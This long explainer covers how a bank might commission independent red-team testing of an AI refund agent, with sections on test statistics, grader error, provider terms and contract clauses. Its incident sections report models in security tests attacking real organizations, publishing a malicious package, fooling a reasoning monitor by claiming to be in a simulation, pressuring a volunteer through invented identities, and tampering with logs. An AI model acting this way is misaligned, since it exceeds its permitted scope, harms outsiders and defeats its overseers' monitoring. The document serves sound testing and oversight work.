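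Real users find problems that scripted tests miss, so the US standards agency NIST used three levels of testing in a pilot of seven applications from five organizations. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) lists them as model testing, red-teaming and field testing. After its scripted tests, the bank could have a small group of people use the agent freely on invented accounts.

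Then the tester runs every test several times, each time in a fresh conversation, because the same message can get different answers. Three Singapore teams had trouble with this. Repeats measure how reliably one attack works but add very little to what the tester knows about other attacks, which matters for the statistics.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the tester makes 300 attempts to get a forbidden refund and none succeeds. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

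(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

Testers seldom have 300 independent ideas, however. They may have 30 ideas and write each one in ten wordings, and if the first wording fails, the other nine probably will too. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the wordings have nothing to do with each other and 1 if all ten always succeed or fail together. For groups of m attempts, the number of independent attempts that n attempts are worth is:

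n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 81 independent ones (300 ÷ 3.7), and the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 3.7% (3 ÷ 81). With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 30, and the bound is about 10%. If no attempt succeeds, the tester can't estimate the correlation from the results, because there is no pattern of successes to measure. The tester has to take the figure from earlier tests or guess it, and should state it in the report. Because wordings of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, testing a new idea is usually more informative than testing ten new wordings of an old one.

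Even a 1% success rate is a problem if an attacker can keep trying. At 1% per independent try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Halving the rate would lower this chance to 39%. Locking the account after five suspicious requests would lower it to about 5% for an attacker with only one account.

By the same formula, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. A guest article in the Singapore report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, mistakenly puts the number at about 10,000, which would catch the failure only 63% of the time.

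These bounds apply only to the kinds of attack in the sample, in the proportions that the tester chose. Real attackers drop what fails, copy what works, and read about new methods as soon as somebody publishes them, rather than choosing at random. A change of language can also matter, since Vulcan found that safeguards that passed in English could fail in Chinese. However large the sample is, it won't cover a method that nobody on the team thought of. The statistics are more reliable for ordinary messages, because the tester can draw those at random from last month's complaints.

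### Checking the graders

Someone has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. For refunds, the tester should check the dummy payment system's ledger, which shows whether the money would have moved. Tone, false promises and leaked information require judgment. Most of the Singapore testers used another language model for at least some of these judgments, and most also used human reviewers, often to check the model's grades.

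The grader's mistakes affect the result. If the grading model misses one in five real failures and reports none in 300 independent attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.25%, rather than the 1% it would be if the grader missed none. False alarms can distort the result more in the ordinary cases. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of 1,000 correct answers produces 20 false failures, which could easily hide five real ones. To estimate both error rates, people who know the refund policy should grade a sample of answers without seeing the model's grades. The sample has to include answers that the model passed.

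A grader can also wrongly accept the agent's own account of events. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic (2026) later checked which of its monitors would have caught the attack. One new kind of monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have missed it because the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this claim. A grader at the bank that reads "the supervisor approved this refund" in the agent's notes could make the same mistake.

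### Report, repair and retest

For each failure, the bank needs the exact messages, the settings, the number of tries, and the likely loss. It also needs a full account of the attacks that didn't work, or it can't tell whether the agent is strong or the test was too short. A success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, which the Fourtitude exercise lacked. The bank's tester could run the same attacks on the integrator's previous release, so the bank can at least see whether 4% is better or worse than before.

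The tester should also say whether each fix belongs in the standing instructions, which an attacker's messages may override, or in the payment connector.

The retest covers the original attacks, new variations that the integrator hasn't seen, and the ordinary cases again. The ordinary cases show whether the agent has simply become more likely to refuse. At Changi Airport, the testers measured this by counting the questions that the chatbot refused but should have answered.

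Repairs often work only partly. Anthropic rebuilt elements of its incidents as tests and gave them to newer models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. It also admits that its earlier tests had not anticipated the incidents. A growing collection of old attacks protects the bank against their return, but someone still has to look for new ones.

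### What real exercises involved

Many of the Singapore teams needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, counting both deployer and tester, and a few needed hundreds of hours. The bank should treat these hours as a minimum, since AI Verify Foundation says that planning took much of the time and left little for running tests. Most tests used a few hundred cases, but two testers used tens or hundreds of thousands. Computing costs seem to have been small, though not every team reported them.

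Most of the applications were also less risky than the bank's agent. Only five served the public, twelve had a person checking the work, and only three used a language model to direct a series of actions. In five cases, the tester worked with a vendor that had built the application for other businesses, so those tests were not buyer-commissioned.

The test results stayed private and the foundation did not ask for them, so nobody outside the teams can say how many serious faults the teams found or how many the deployers repaired. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can test a live service within a month if its owner cooperates, but it provides no evidence about how much safer the services became.

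Singapore made the program permanent in July 2025, under the name Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Engagements last up to three months and end in a published case study or report, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results are confidential and no certificate is issued. The deployer pays any fee the tester charges, and the government was working on a partial subsidy. The rules also include a warning that testers may use the program to win business, particularly if they have already tested a system for free.

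By May 2026, the program had supported tests of 30 applications, a total that appears to include the pilot's 17. AI Verify Foundation (2026) lists the latest 13. They include accounting software with autonomous agents, a second Fourtitude chatbot, and a Thai company's internal assistant, which Vulcan tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, which would help a bank that can't judge a tester's skill itself.

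These exercises mostly test what a system does. Kim and colleagues also examine the people around it. Their assurance framework has a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each group, a rubric that rates both the work and its results, and a template for the report. At the bank, an interviewer might ask questions that can't be answered by messaging the agent, such as who loads the refund policy, who can raise the $50 limit, and what staff read before they approve a larger payment.

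Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the framework is usable and helps assessors find problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need room to adapt it and that the timing of an assessment matters. The evidence is limited because the researchers applied the framework themselves, and to only two systems. They did not try to show that good procedures cause good results. The bank would want its test to include interviews as well as attacks on the system.

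### When the test itself does harm

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers learned that their models had attacked real organizations during safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traced its cases to test environments from Irregular, an outside testing firm. In the exercises, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed left it connected.

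In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, and the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website in an Irregular test, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real one. Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune (2026). Irregular said in a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that no model had broken out of a sealed environment and that no issues remained open. One firm's mistake affected three developers, and the same could happen wherever a few testers serve a whole industry.

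Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, saying the models had believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that claim. The models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. Anthropic still thinks properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents went beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents what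 they could not do online. The institute's general security monitoring caught the activity three days after it began, and staff then stopped it within about an hour.

These agents were told to attack something, and the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. A refund agent is much less likely to do anything like that, but the mistakes behind the incidents are ordinary. The dummy payment system might still be connected to the real one, or an invented customer might have a real person's email address. Before the first attempt, the tester should check from inside the copy that the bank's live systems can't be reached, and use passwords that work nowhere else. The written scope should name what is off limits. Someone with the authority to stop the test should watch it as it runs.

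Good records limit the damage when these precautions fail. Anthropic could search for incidents because it had kept its transcripts. Its first search, of about 141,000 runs, still missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light only in August. The bank's tester should keep:

- the written permission and scope, with dates;
- the model version and settings, with copies of the instructions and documents;
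- an index of every run, including abandoned ones, and the reason for leaving any out of the results;
- each conversation in full, with the agent's actions and the ledger entries;
- the grader's instructions and version, and the human grades used to check it;
- every outside connection that the test environment made.

The tested system should have no way to alter the test records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. With complete records, a second tester could repeat a disputed attempt months later if the frontier provider still offers the same model version.

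## What do providers' standard terms let customers test today?

The bank's tester spends much of the test trying to get past safeguards, which OpenAI's business agreement forbids. In the version published in May 2025, customers promise not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations for the Services" or let their users do so. The clause has no exception for testing.

OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards is fairly new. Its earlier *Business Terms*, which seem to date from late 2023, listed seven restrictions, including bans on extracting the model and using its output to build a competitor, but none on bypassing safeguards. The current agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. It very probably keeps the ban, because OpenAI used nearly the same words in its consumer terms of that date, and the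 same words in the agreement for US government buyers that the General Services Administration approved in April 2026.

Customers must also follow the provider's usage policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", but define neither phrase. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, prohibits intentionally bypassing the guardrails in Anthropic's products "without prior authorization". Its two examples are prompt injection and jailbreaking (using prompts to get a model to break its safety rules). The prohibition therefore covers the bank's main method of attack, but the wording makes clear that a customer can ask for permission to use it.

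The integrator or its cloud host has signed these terms, but the bank hasn't. The account holder is responsible for everything that happens under its account. Anthropic also applies its usage policy directly to the end users of products built on its models, which would include a tester typing into the bank's chat window. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), from the law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot built on Claude may be exposed to the conduct of its own users. The integrator already runs that risk whenever a dishonest customer tries to trick the agent, and a commissioned test adds several hundred attempts in a few weeks.

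### Five questions for each provider

Apart from its usage policy, Anthropic's main document for business customers is Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which date from June 2025 and had not changed when ConductAtlas last checked them in October 2026. For a customer who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, the standard terms give these answers:

| May the customer... | OpenAI | Anthropic |
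|---|---|---|
| Measure ordinary performance? | Yes | Yes, though no clause mentions benchmarks |
| Try to defeat safeguards? | No, unless OpenAI approves an exception | Only with prior authorization |
| Test the provider's infrastructure? | Only within OpenAI's bug bounty rules | Only with Anthropic's authorization |
| Give an outside tester access? | Yes, as a user under the customer's account, but without sharing logins or API keys | No clause |
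| Publish the results? | No clause on results, but public statements about the relationship need written permission | No clause |

"No clause" means that the terms neither permit nor specifically ban the testing, so the outcome of any dispute would depend on more general rules.

Many integrators rent a model from a cloud host instead. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI must also comply with that host's policies. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to them, even though Anthropic has no access to their conversations on those platforms. The integrator may therefore need permission from both companies, and the host may be the one that notices the attacks. Anthropic's permission doesn't bind Amazon or Google, so the bank should have its integrator ask the host the same five questions. The same applies to a customer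 who rents an OpenAI model from Microsoft.

It can also be hard to tell which version of the rules applies. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bound a customer to the policies in effect when the customer last signed an order or renewed its service. If the current agreement works the same way, an integrator that renewed in March 2026 may still be under the previous usage policy.

### What the bank can test without asking the provider

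Under the standard terms, customers can safely send the thousand ordinary messages needed to measure how often the agent gets refunds wrong. OpenAI expressly allows "model evaluation and benchmarking". Anthropic makes customers responsible for evaluating whether the model's outputs suit the intended use, which they can hardly do without testing.

Providers' terms limit how test results can be used. OpenAI forbids anyone to use its models' outputs to train a substitute for them, including outputs from an evaluation that someone later supplies for that purpose. A testing firm can keep the transcripts as evidence, but it can't sell them to another AI developer as training data. Anthropic bans training any AI model on its outputs without authorization, which could apply to a firm that wants to train its own grading model on the bank's transcripts. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let customers train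 models that classify data, provided they kept those models to themselves. OpenAI also bans getting around usage limits, so the tester must stay within the account's limits.

The bank and the integrator can authorize tests of their own parts of the system without anyone else's consent. This covers the payment connector, the document store, the customer database and the staff who review larger refunds. Anthropic bans hacking but allows security testing by a system's owner or by someone the owner has authorized. The bank's tester may therefore use Claude to help with a penetration test of the bank's own servers. Anthropic's automatic blocks on cybersecurity work may stop some requests, but testers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program to have the blocks adjusted.

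The tester can learn a lot without involving the model. It can write the $5,000 payment request that a tricked agent would send, submit it directly to the connector, and see whether the connector rejects it. It can also give a misleading summary to the staff who approve larger refunds and see whether they read the full conversation. Neither test uses the provider's service, so the provider's terms don't apply. These tests show how much a successful attack could cost the bank, but not how often attacks would succeed.

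### Whose safeguard is it?

To find out how often an attack would succeed, the tester has to attack the agent with its model running. The terms for such tests are much less clear than they look in the table, because a deployed system contains safeguards from several companies.

Some attacks clearly need the provider's permission. The bank may want to know whether a customer could get its agent to write a racist joke or explain how to make a weapon. The provider built the model's refusals, so a tester who defeats them has circumvented the provider's safeguards on any reading of the terms.

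The refund attack is harder to classify. Suppose the tester persuades the bank's agent to pay a $40 refund that the bank's policy forbids. The bank wrote that policy, whereas OpenAI's bans concern "our safeguards" and protective measures "for the Services". On this reading, the tester has broken the bank's rule with the bank's permission and has not violated OpenAI's bans.

But the attack probably worked by getting the model to follow a customer's message instead of the integrator's instructions. Providers train their models to resist this, so a provider could say that the resistance is itself a safeguard. Anthropic's policy somewhat supports this reading, since it lists prompt injection as an example. However, it describes prompt injection as a way of making the model "produce harmful outputs", and it's debatable whether a wrong $40 refund is harmful in the sense Anthropic meant.

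OpenAI's phrase "unsolicited safety testing" is similarly unclear because it doesn't say who must request the test. If it means testing that OpenAI did not request, nearly every commissioned test breaks the rule. It could instead mean testing that the owner of the tested system did not request, in which case the bank's test is fine because both the bank and the integrator asked for it. The phrase comes shortly after a ban on breaching "another's system or property", which gives the second reading a little support. The permission for model evaluation also helps, because testing safety is a form of evaluation. But OpenAI initially decides whether to suspend the account, so the bank would be unwise to rely on the reading that suits it.

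It is sensible for the integrator to get permission before any attack on the running agent, especially if the agent runs on Claude. For refunds, this is more cautious than the wording strictly requires, but asking takes some time and an integrator that guesses wrong could lose its account.

### Asking for permission

OpenAI grants exceptions "case-by-case" to specific partners, for uses that benefit society and have appropriate safeguards. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and it may require written terms. Each approval covers only a specific partner, use and set of conditions, so a testing firm with permission to attack one bank's agent would need to ask again for the next bank. The policy's only example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement, so a bank can't easily predict how OpenAI would treat a private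 test of a refund agent. The policy also sets no deadline for an answer.

Anthropic's policy mentions prior authorization but gives no procedure or criteria for getting it. Anthropic's two verification programs, for cybersecurity and life sciences, adjust safeguards for people who use Claude in sensitive work. They would suit a firm that uses Claude to look for flaws in other software but are a poor fit for one that wants to attack a customer-service agent. Nothing in the policy suggests that acceptance into either program also permits prompt injection.

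A useful request would name the tester, the accounts, the dates and the kinds of attack, and explain where the records will go. The integrator has to send it, or the cloud host if that is how the integrator gets the model. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a signed order form outranked the usage policies in a conflict, so a permission written there would be worth more than a friendly email. (The wording of such a permission is a matter for negotiation.)

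### Letting the tester in

OpenAI's agreement makes it fairly easy to give outside testers access, since its definition of a customer's "End Users" includes consultants and agents whom the customer authorizes. However, each account must belong to one person, so the integrator should create a separate account for each tester who needs a login. Customers also may not transfer API keys (the passwords that let software call the model) to anyone else. For automated attacks, the integrator can keep its key on its own servers and give the testing firm a way to send messages to the bank's agent. The test then also covers the integrator's instructions and filters.

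Anthropic's terms have no clause on outside testers, but some of its general rules affect the choice of firm. Customers may not give access to a person or entity that Anthropic has banned, so the bank should ask whether Anthropic has ever banned the firm, perhaps over earlier testing. Both providers also restrict use to the countries they support, which could rule out a tester working from an unsupported country.

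The tester may need confidential documents as well as access. Both agreements let the customer share the provider's confidential information with agents who need it and who accept equivalent duties of secrecy. OpenAI's confidential documents include outside security audit reports, which customers could request once a year under the May 2025 agreement. OpenAI's November 2024 security measures also state that its services are penetration-tested at least annually and that customers can request summary details. The bank can't have its own tester probe OpenAI's servers, but it can find out whether someone else has tested them. This is a tolerable substitute for a refund agent, since a fraudster has much easier targets than a provider's data center.

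Under both agreements the customer owns the model's outputs, so it is largely free to publish the transcripts. The publicity clause in OpenAI's agreement is more likely to cause a problem, because it bars either side from making public statements about the relationship without written permission. A report that gave the attack success rate for "our agent, built on an OpenAI model" could fall under that clause. The integrator could leave out the provider's name, but other banks would then learn much less from the report. A customer of Anthropic has more freedom here, but it must still leave out anything Anthropic shared in confidence.

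### If the provider suspends the account

If a customer tests without asking permission, the provider's monitoring could flag a burst of messages that claim to come from supervisors. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated detection and revoking access, mostly in connection with violence, and also mentions attempts to circumvent safeguards. Refund attacks may well go unnoticed, because they are mild compared with the abuse that such systems look for. A test that also tries to obtain weapons instructions is more likely to be detected.

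If Anthropic suspects a violation of its usage policy, it may warn the customer or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Its commercial terms set a slightly higher bar for suspension, allowing it when Anthropic "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or a user has broken the rules or that someone is attacking the service. Anthropic then makes reasonable efforts to send written notice, and restores access as soon as reasonably possible once the customer has fixed the problem. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses during the suspension, including lost data and profits.

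Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, if one user broke the rules, OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and could step in itself if the customer failed to act promptly. This could help the bank, because a tester with a separate account could lose access without affecting other users. But OpenAI could also suspend the customer's entire access for a violation, without prior notice where reasonably necessary. According to ConductAtlas, the current version also allows suspension for violating the agreement or policies. Customers can appeal, but they have no guaranteed date for an answer.

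US government buyers are better protected against suspension. Under the agreement approved in April 2026, OpenAI may suspend them only if the law requires it or to deal with a "Security Emergency", and only for as long as is reasonably necessary. Under an addendum, any suspension over a violation goes through the government's contract-disputes process. But an emergency includes any use that could reasonably result in a security risk or a credible risk of harm, so a test attack on an agent with a payment tool might qualify if nobody had told OpenAI that the money was fake.

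A suspension may do the most harm to companies that had nothing to do with the test. If an integrator serves a dozen banks from one account and the provider suspends that account, all twelve lose their agents. A separate account for testing lowers this risk if the integrator tells the provider what it is for. Anthropic prohibits creating extra accounts to avoid detection and using a different account to get around a ban, so a suspended tester can't just switch accounts. Even a declared test account doesn't fully protect the other banks, because Anthropic can suspend "any portion or all" of a customer's access.

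A customer whose test harms an outsider could face more than suspension. Both providers require customers to cover certain third-party claims arising from use that breaks their rules, and neither provider's liability cap applies to that duty. If an integrator's unauthorized test attacked a real company, as tests did in the summer of 2026, and the victim sued the provider, the integrator could have to pay the provider's defense costs as well as the damages. The integrator therefore has a strong reason to insist on written permission before letting the bank's tester use the account.

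### Terms that require testing

The agreements that restrict testing also make customers responsible for checking how well the system works. OpenAI's customers are "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and appropriate for their use. Anthropic's customers must evaluate outputs before using or sharing them, which includes deciding where a human should review them. Neither provider specifies how to test or how much, and neither requires an outside tester.

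The two sets of rules can conflict. A responsible evaluation of an agent that can pay out money would include attempts to trick it. Without those attempts, an integrator has arguably not evaluated whether the agent suits its use, but making them on Claude without asking may break the usage policy. Permission resolves the conflict, but the provider then controls whether the customer can meet its own responsibility.

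Some terms withdraw legal protection from customers who neglect safeguards. OpenAI promises to cover customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. Under its *Service Terms*, this protection does not apply if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filtering or safety features that OpenAI provided. A customer can meet this condition by leaving the features on, without checking that they work.

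Microsoft went further when it extended its copyright protection to customers of its Azure OpenAI service in late 2023. To qualify, customers had to test their product for output that reproduced other people's material, through red-teaming or systematic measurement, and keep a report to show Microsoft if somebody made a claim. A large vendor can therefore make customer testing a routine condition of business. But Microsoft required these tests to protect itself against copyright suits, so the bank could have passed them even if its agent gave refunds to anyone.

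Government customers who use OpenAI's models through its FedRAMP environment, a version accredited for federal use, must run moderation software and notify OpenAI if they notice a marked rise in severe abuse. A red-team exercise could easily produce such a rise, so these customers would do well to tell OpenAI about the exercise in advance.

### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or sue testers who act in good faith within stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that AI companies' terms, and the way companies enforced them, discouraged independent researchers from doing good-faith safety work or publishing what they found. For research in the public interest, they asked the major developers for a legal safe harbor, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect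 them from losing their accounts. They did not think that programs in which a company selects its researchers were an adequate substitute.

The legal worry comes from computer-misuse laws, which punish unauthorized access to computers. In the United States, the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person exceeds authorized access by entering off-limits parts of a system, not merely by misusing parts they are allowed to enter. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. A tester who breaks a usage policy through an account they are allowed to use is therefore more likely to face a suspension or a contract claim than a prosecution. How these laws treat prompt injection is less settled, and other countries have their own rules, so the bank's tester should still have written consent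 from each company whose systems they access.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy includes the general promise that Longpre and colleagues wanted. OpenAI has made narrower promises through bug bounties, programs that reward outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI authorized testing that complied with its program's policy, and gave that policy precedence over conflicting agreements, in rules it had posted on the platform Bugcrowd by July 2024. Within the program's scope, this comes close to a safe harbor.

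A newer OpenAI bounty covers misuse and safety problems that fall outside conventional security. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that a finding must concern a flaw in an active OpenAI product that an attacker could use to cause material harm. The flaw must be consistently reproducible and have a clear fix, and researchers may use only their own test accounts as victims.

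These conditions exclude most of what the bank needs. The bank's agent is the integrator's product, so an attack on the refund tool would fall outside the program even if the weakness lay in OpenAI's model. The tester might be able to reproduce the weakness in one of OpenAI's own products and report it that way. But the Bugcrowd rules required researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorized its release, which OpenAI aimed to do within 90 days. A tester that has promised the bank a full report within a month could be unable to meet both obligations, so it should agree with the bank beforehand whether it will submit anything to a bounty.

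Anthropic's usage policy also allows bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure programs as an exception to its ban on hacking, but that exception does not extend to its ban on jailbreaking and prompt injection. Marks & Clerk report that model testing and research remain outside Anthropic's new rule against sustained and needless cruelty to its models, which could otherwise have applied to a tester who sends hundreds of furious complaints. In none of these provisions does Anthropic promise anything specific to a professional whom a customer pays to attack the customer's own deployed system.

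## What would a contract need to say to give the buyer this right?

The bank can't rely on standard terms to protect its tester, so it has to negotiate its own clause. The clause below is an illustration, with made-up deadlines and amounts. An "upstream supplier" is any company, including the frontier provider, that hosts the model or supplies it to the integrator.

> **Illustrative terms for the Bank's right to test the Service**
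>
> 1. The Bank may commission a test of the Service before launch, once a year after that, and after any serious incident or any change to the model, instructions, filters or tools.
> 2. The Integrator will give the tester a copy of the Service that matches Schedule 1, which lists every component and its version, and will not change the copy during the test.
> 3. The Bank chooses the tester. The Integrator may object within five working days, and only because the tester competes with it or has mishandled confidential information.
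> 4. Within 15 working days of the Bank's request, the Integrator will provide automated access, the standing instructions, logs of each step, a dummy payment system and an engineer to answer questions.
> 5. The tester may attack the Service within the scope in Schedule 2, including by prompt injection and by trying to bypass safeguards. Neither the Integrator nor any upstream supplier will treat this as a breach, or suspend or limit an account because of it. Any of them may pause the test for up to two working days to prevent harm to outsiders.
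> 6. The Bank owns the report and may show it to regulators, auditors, insurers and upstream suppliers at any time. After 90 days, the Bank may publish the report, but must leave out the Integrator's confidential instructions and the details of any attack that has not been fixed.
> 7. If the Service exceeds a limit in Schedule 3, the Integrator will stop the harm within two working days, if necessary by disabling a tool, and repair the fault within 30 days. The tester will then repeat the failed tests and try new variations.
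> 8. The Integrator will give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions, filters or tools, and will keep the old version running until the Bank has had 30 days to retest.
> 9. The Bank pays the tester. The Integrator provides up to 40 hours of free support a year, and pays for any retest that follows a failure.
> 10. If the Integrator misses a deadline, the Bank may switch off the affected function and stop paying for it. After 30 more days, the Bank may end the contract without penalty.
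> 11. Before launch, the Integrator will obtain every upstream supplier's signed agreement to paragraphs 5, 6 and 8, which the Bank may enforce directly.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

If the contract has no fixed trigger, the integrator can agree to a test and then keep postponing it until the agent is live. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template for public bodies that buy AI with serious effects on safety or rights, let the buyer audit the supplier once per calendar year or after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial only if the supplier had not planned it in its first assessment of the system. An integrator whose first assessment included a move to the provider's next model could therefore make that move without triggering an extra audit. The bank's clause avoids this problem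 by listing the changes that trigger a test.

A right to test "the product" would let the integrator offer a demonstration version that has no payment tool. Schedule 1 prevents this. It also fixes the version, so the integrator can't quietly strengthen a filter during the test.

If the integrator could reject a tester without giving a reason, it could keep rejecting firms until the bank proposed one it liked. But the integrator could fairly object if the tester were a competitor, who would get to read its instructions. The clause therefore allows only two objections.

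A right to test is worth little if the tester can't reach the system. Under the European Commission's template, the supplier must provide information, explain how it manages risk, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. This list doesn't mention the running system, so an auditor could spend a week at the integrator's offices without sending the agent a message.

A contract can easily omit protection from suspension, or even remove it by accident. The National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), part of a series for companies that buy AI, recommends giving the customer a right to run red-team tests and banning attempts to circumvent safeguards. If a bank copied both terms into its contract, the ban would prohibit most of what red-teamers do, so the ban needs an exception for authorized tests.

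The integrator can reasonably ask the bank to keep its standing instructions secret. But a broad confidentiality clause could also stop the bank from warning its regulator or the provider whose model has the weakness. If the bank doesn't own the report, it may also need the integrator's consent to show the findings to the next tester. The European Commission's template lets the buyer publish an audit's conclusions. The bank's clause delays publication, because a report that describes a working attack would help fraudsters until somebody fixes the fault.

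Without a deadline for repairs, the integrator can accept every finding and schedule the work for a release next year. Under the template, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline in its report, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. A fixed number of days leaves less to argue about than a "reasonable" deadline. But the integrator can't retrain the provider's model, so it may be unable to remove the cause of a successful prompt injection. The bank's clause therefore requires the integrator to stop the harm first, which it can do by having the payment connector reject the request.

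An update can make a test result out of date. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F*, a procurement guide for criminal-justice agencies, recommends notice of any change, new validation after updates, and a right to refuse updates that change the system's risks. The right to refuse is the hardest to deliver, because the integrator can keep the old version running only while the provider still offers the old model.

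If the contract doesn't mention cost, the integrator can charge so much for its engineers' time that the bank gives up. Under the European Commission's rule, the buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its work, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. The supplier can't stop performing the contract because of a dispute over the fee. The rule is sensible, although it gives a supplier one more reason to contest a finding. Under the bank's clause, the integrator pays only for retests, which keeps the sum in dispute small.

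Finally, the contract should specify remedies, because without them a bank could learn that its agent is unsafe and still owe the full monthly fee. The National Law Review series recommends a right to end the contract after safety failures. A bank with no replacement ready will hesitate to use that right, so a smaller remedy, such as switching off the agent's ability to issue refunds and paying a lower fee, is probably more useful.

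### Why the model provider has to agree

If the bank and the integrator sign everything except paragraph 11, the cloud host could notice the tester's prompt injections and suspend the integrator's account. The host would not be breaking a promise to the bank, because it never made one. The bank might be able to claim money from the integrator, but the suspension would still take the bank's agent offline and end the test.

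The integrator is in an even worse position, because its own contract with the provider may forbid the test it has promised the bank. If it does, the integrator must break one contract or the other. An integrator that notices the conflict in time will either refuse to sign the bank's contract or add the words "subject to our suppliers' terms", which let the provider decide whether the test goes ahead.

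The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which passes the duty up the chain, as in the General Services Administration's draft clause for US federal buyers. But if the provider breaks its promise to the integrator, the integrator may not want to pursue a company it depends on. In many legal systems, the bank can enforce a promise in a contract it didn't sign only if that contract clearly gives it the right, which is why paragraph 11 ends as it does. A short letter of consent from the provider to the bank would have the same effect.

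Paragraphs 5, 6 and 8 require the provider to tolerate attacks within a written scope, let the bank share the tester's findings, and give notice before changing or retiring the model. They don't require it to give access to the model's internals or to fix the weaknesses the tester finds. These limited terms are easier for the provider to accept, but they also allow it to do nothing about a serious weakness that the tester reports.

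If the provider refuses, the bank can ask the integrator to guarantee that it has permission for the test and to pay the bank's losses if it doesn't. The National Law Review series similarly recommends that the contract specify who is responsible when an upstream provider's terms conflict with the customer's needs. The guarantee gives the integrator a good reason to ask the provider before the test, but it doesn't keep the agent running if the provider objects during the test.

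### What procurement guides ask for

Some guides tell buyers to demand documents, some an audit right, and others the right to test the system itself. The most demanding guides would let the buyer bring in an outside tester of its choice, as the bank's clause does.

The European Commission's template gives the buyer a right to an audit but does not clearly give it a right to commission independent testing. The supplier tests the system, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks, and hands over the records. The buyer may hire an independent auditor to check whether the supplier is meeting its obligations. The supplier must also cooperate with any "other type of inspection". A buyer could argue that this includes attacking the live system, though the supplier could dispute that reading.

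That template is for AI that EU law classes as high-risk. A lighter version for other systems has no audit section, according to a comparison published by the Oregon State Bar. The bank's refund agent would probably not be classed as high-risk, although it pays out money. The same comparison reports that private companies have begun to borrow both versions, so a bank's lawyer could easily use the lighter one and get no audit right.

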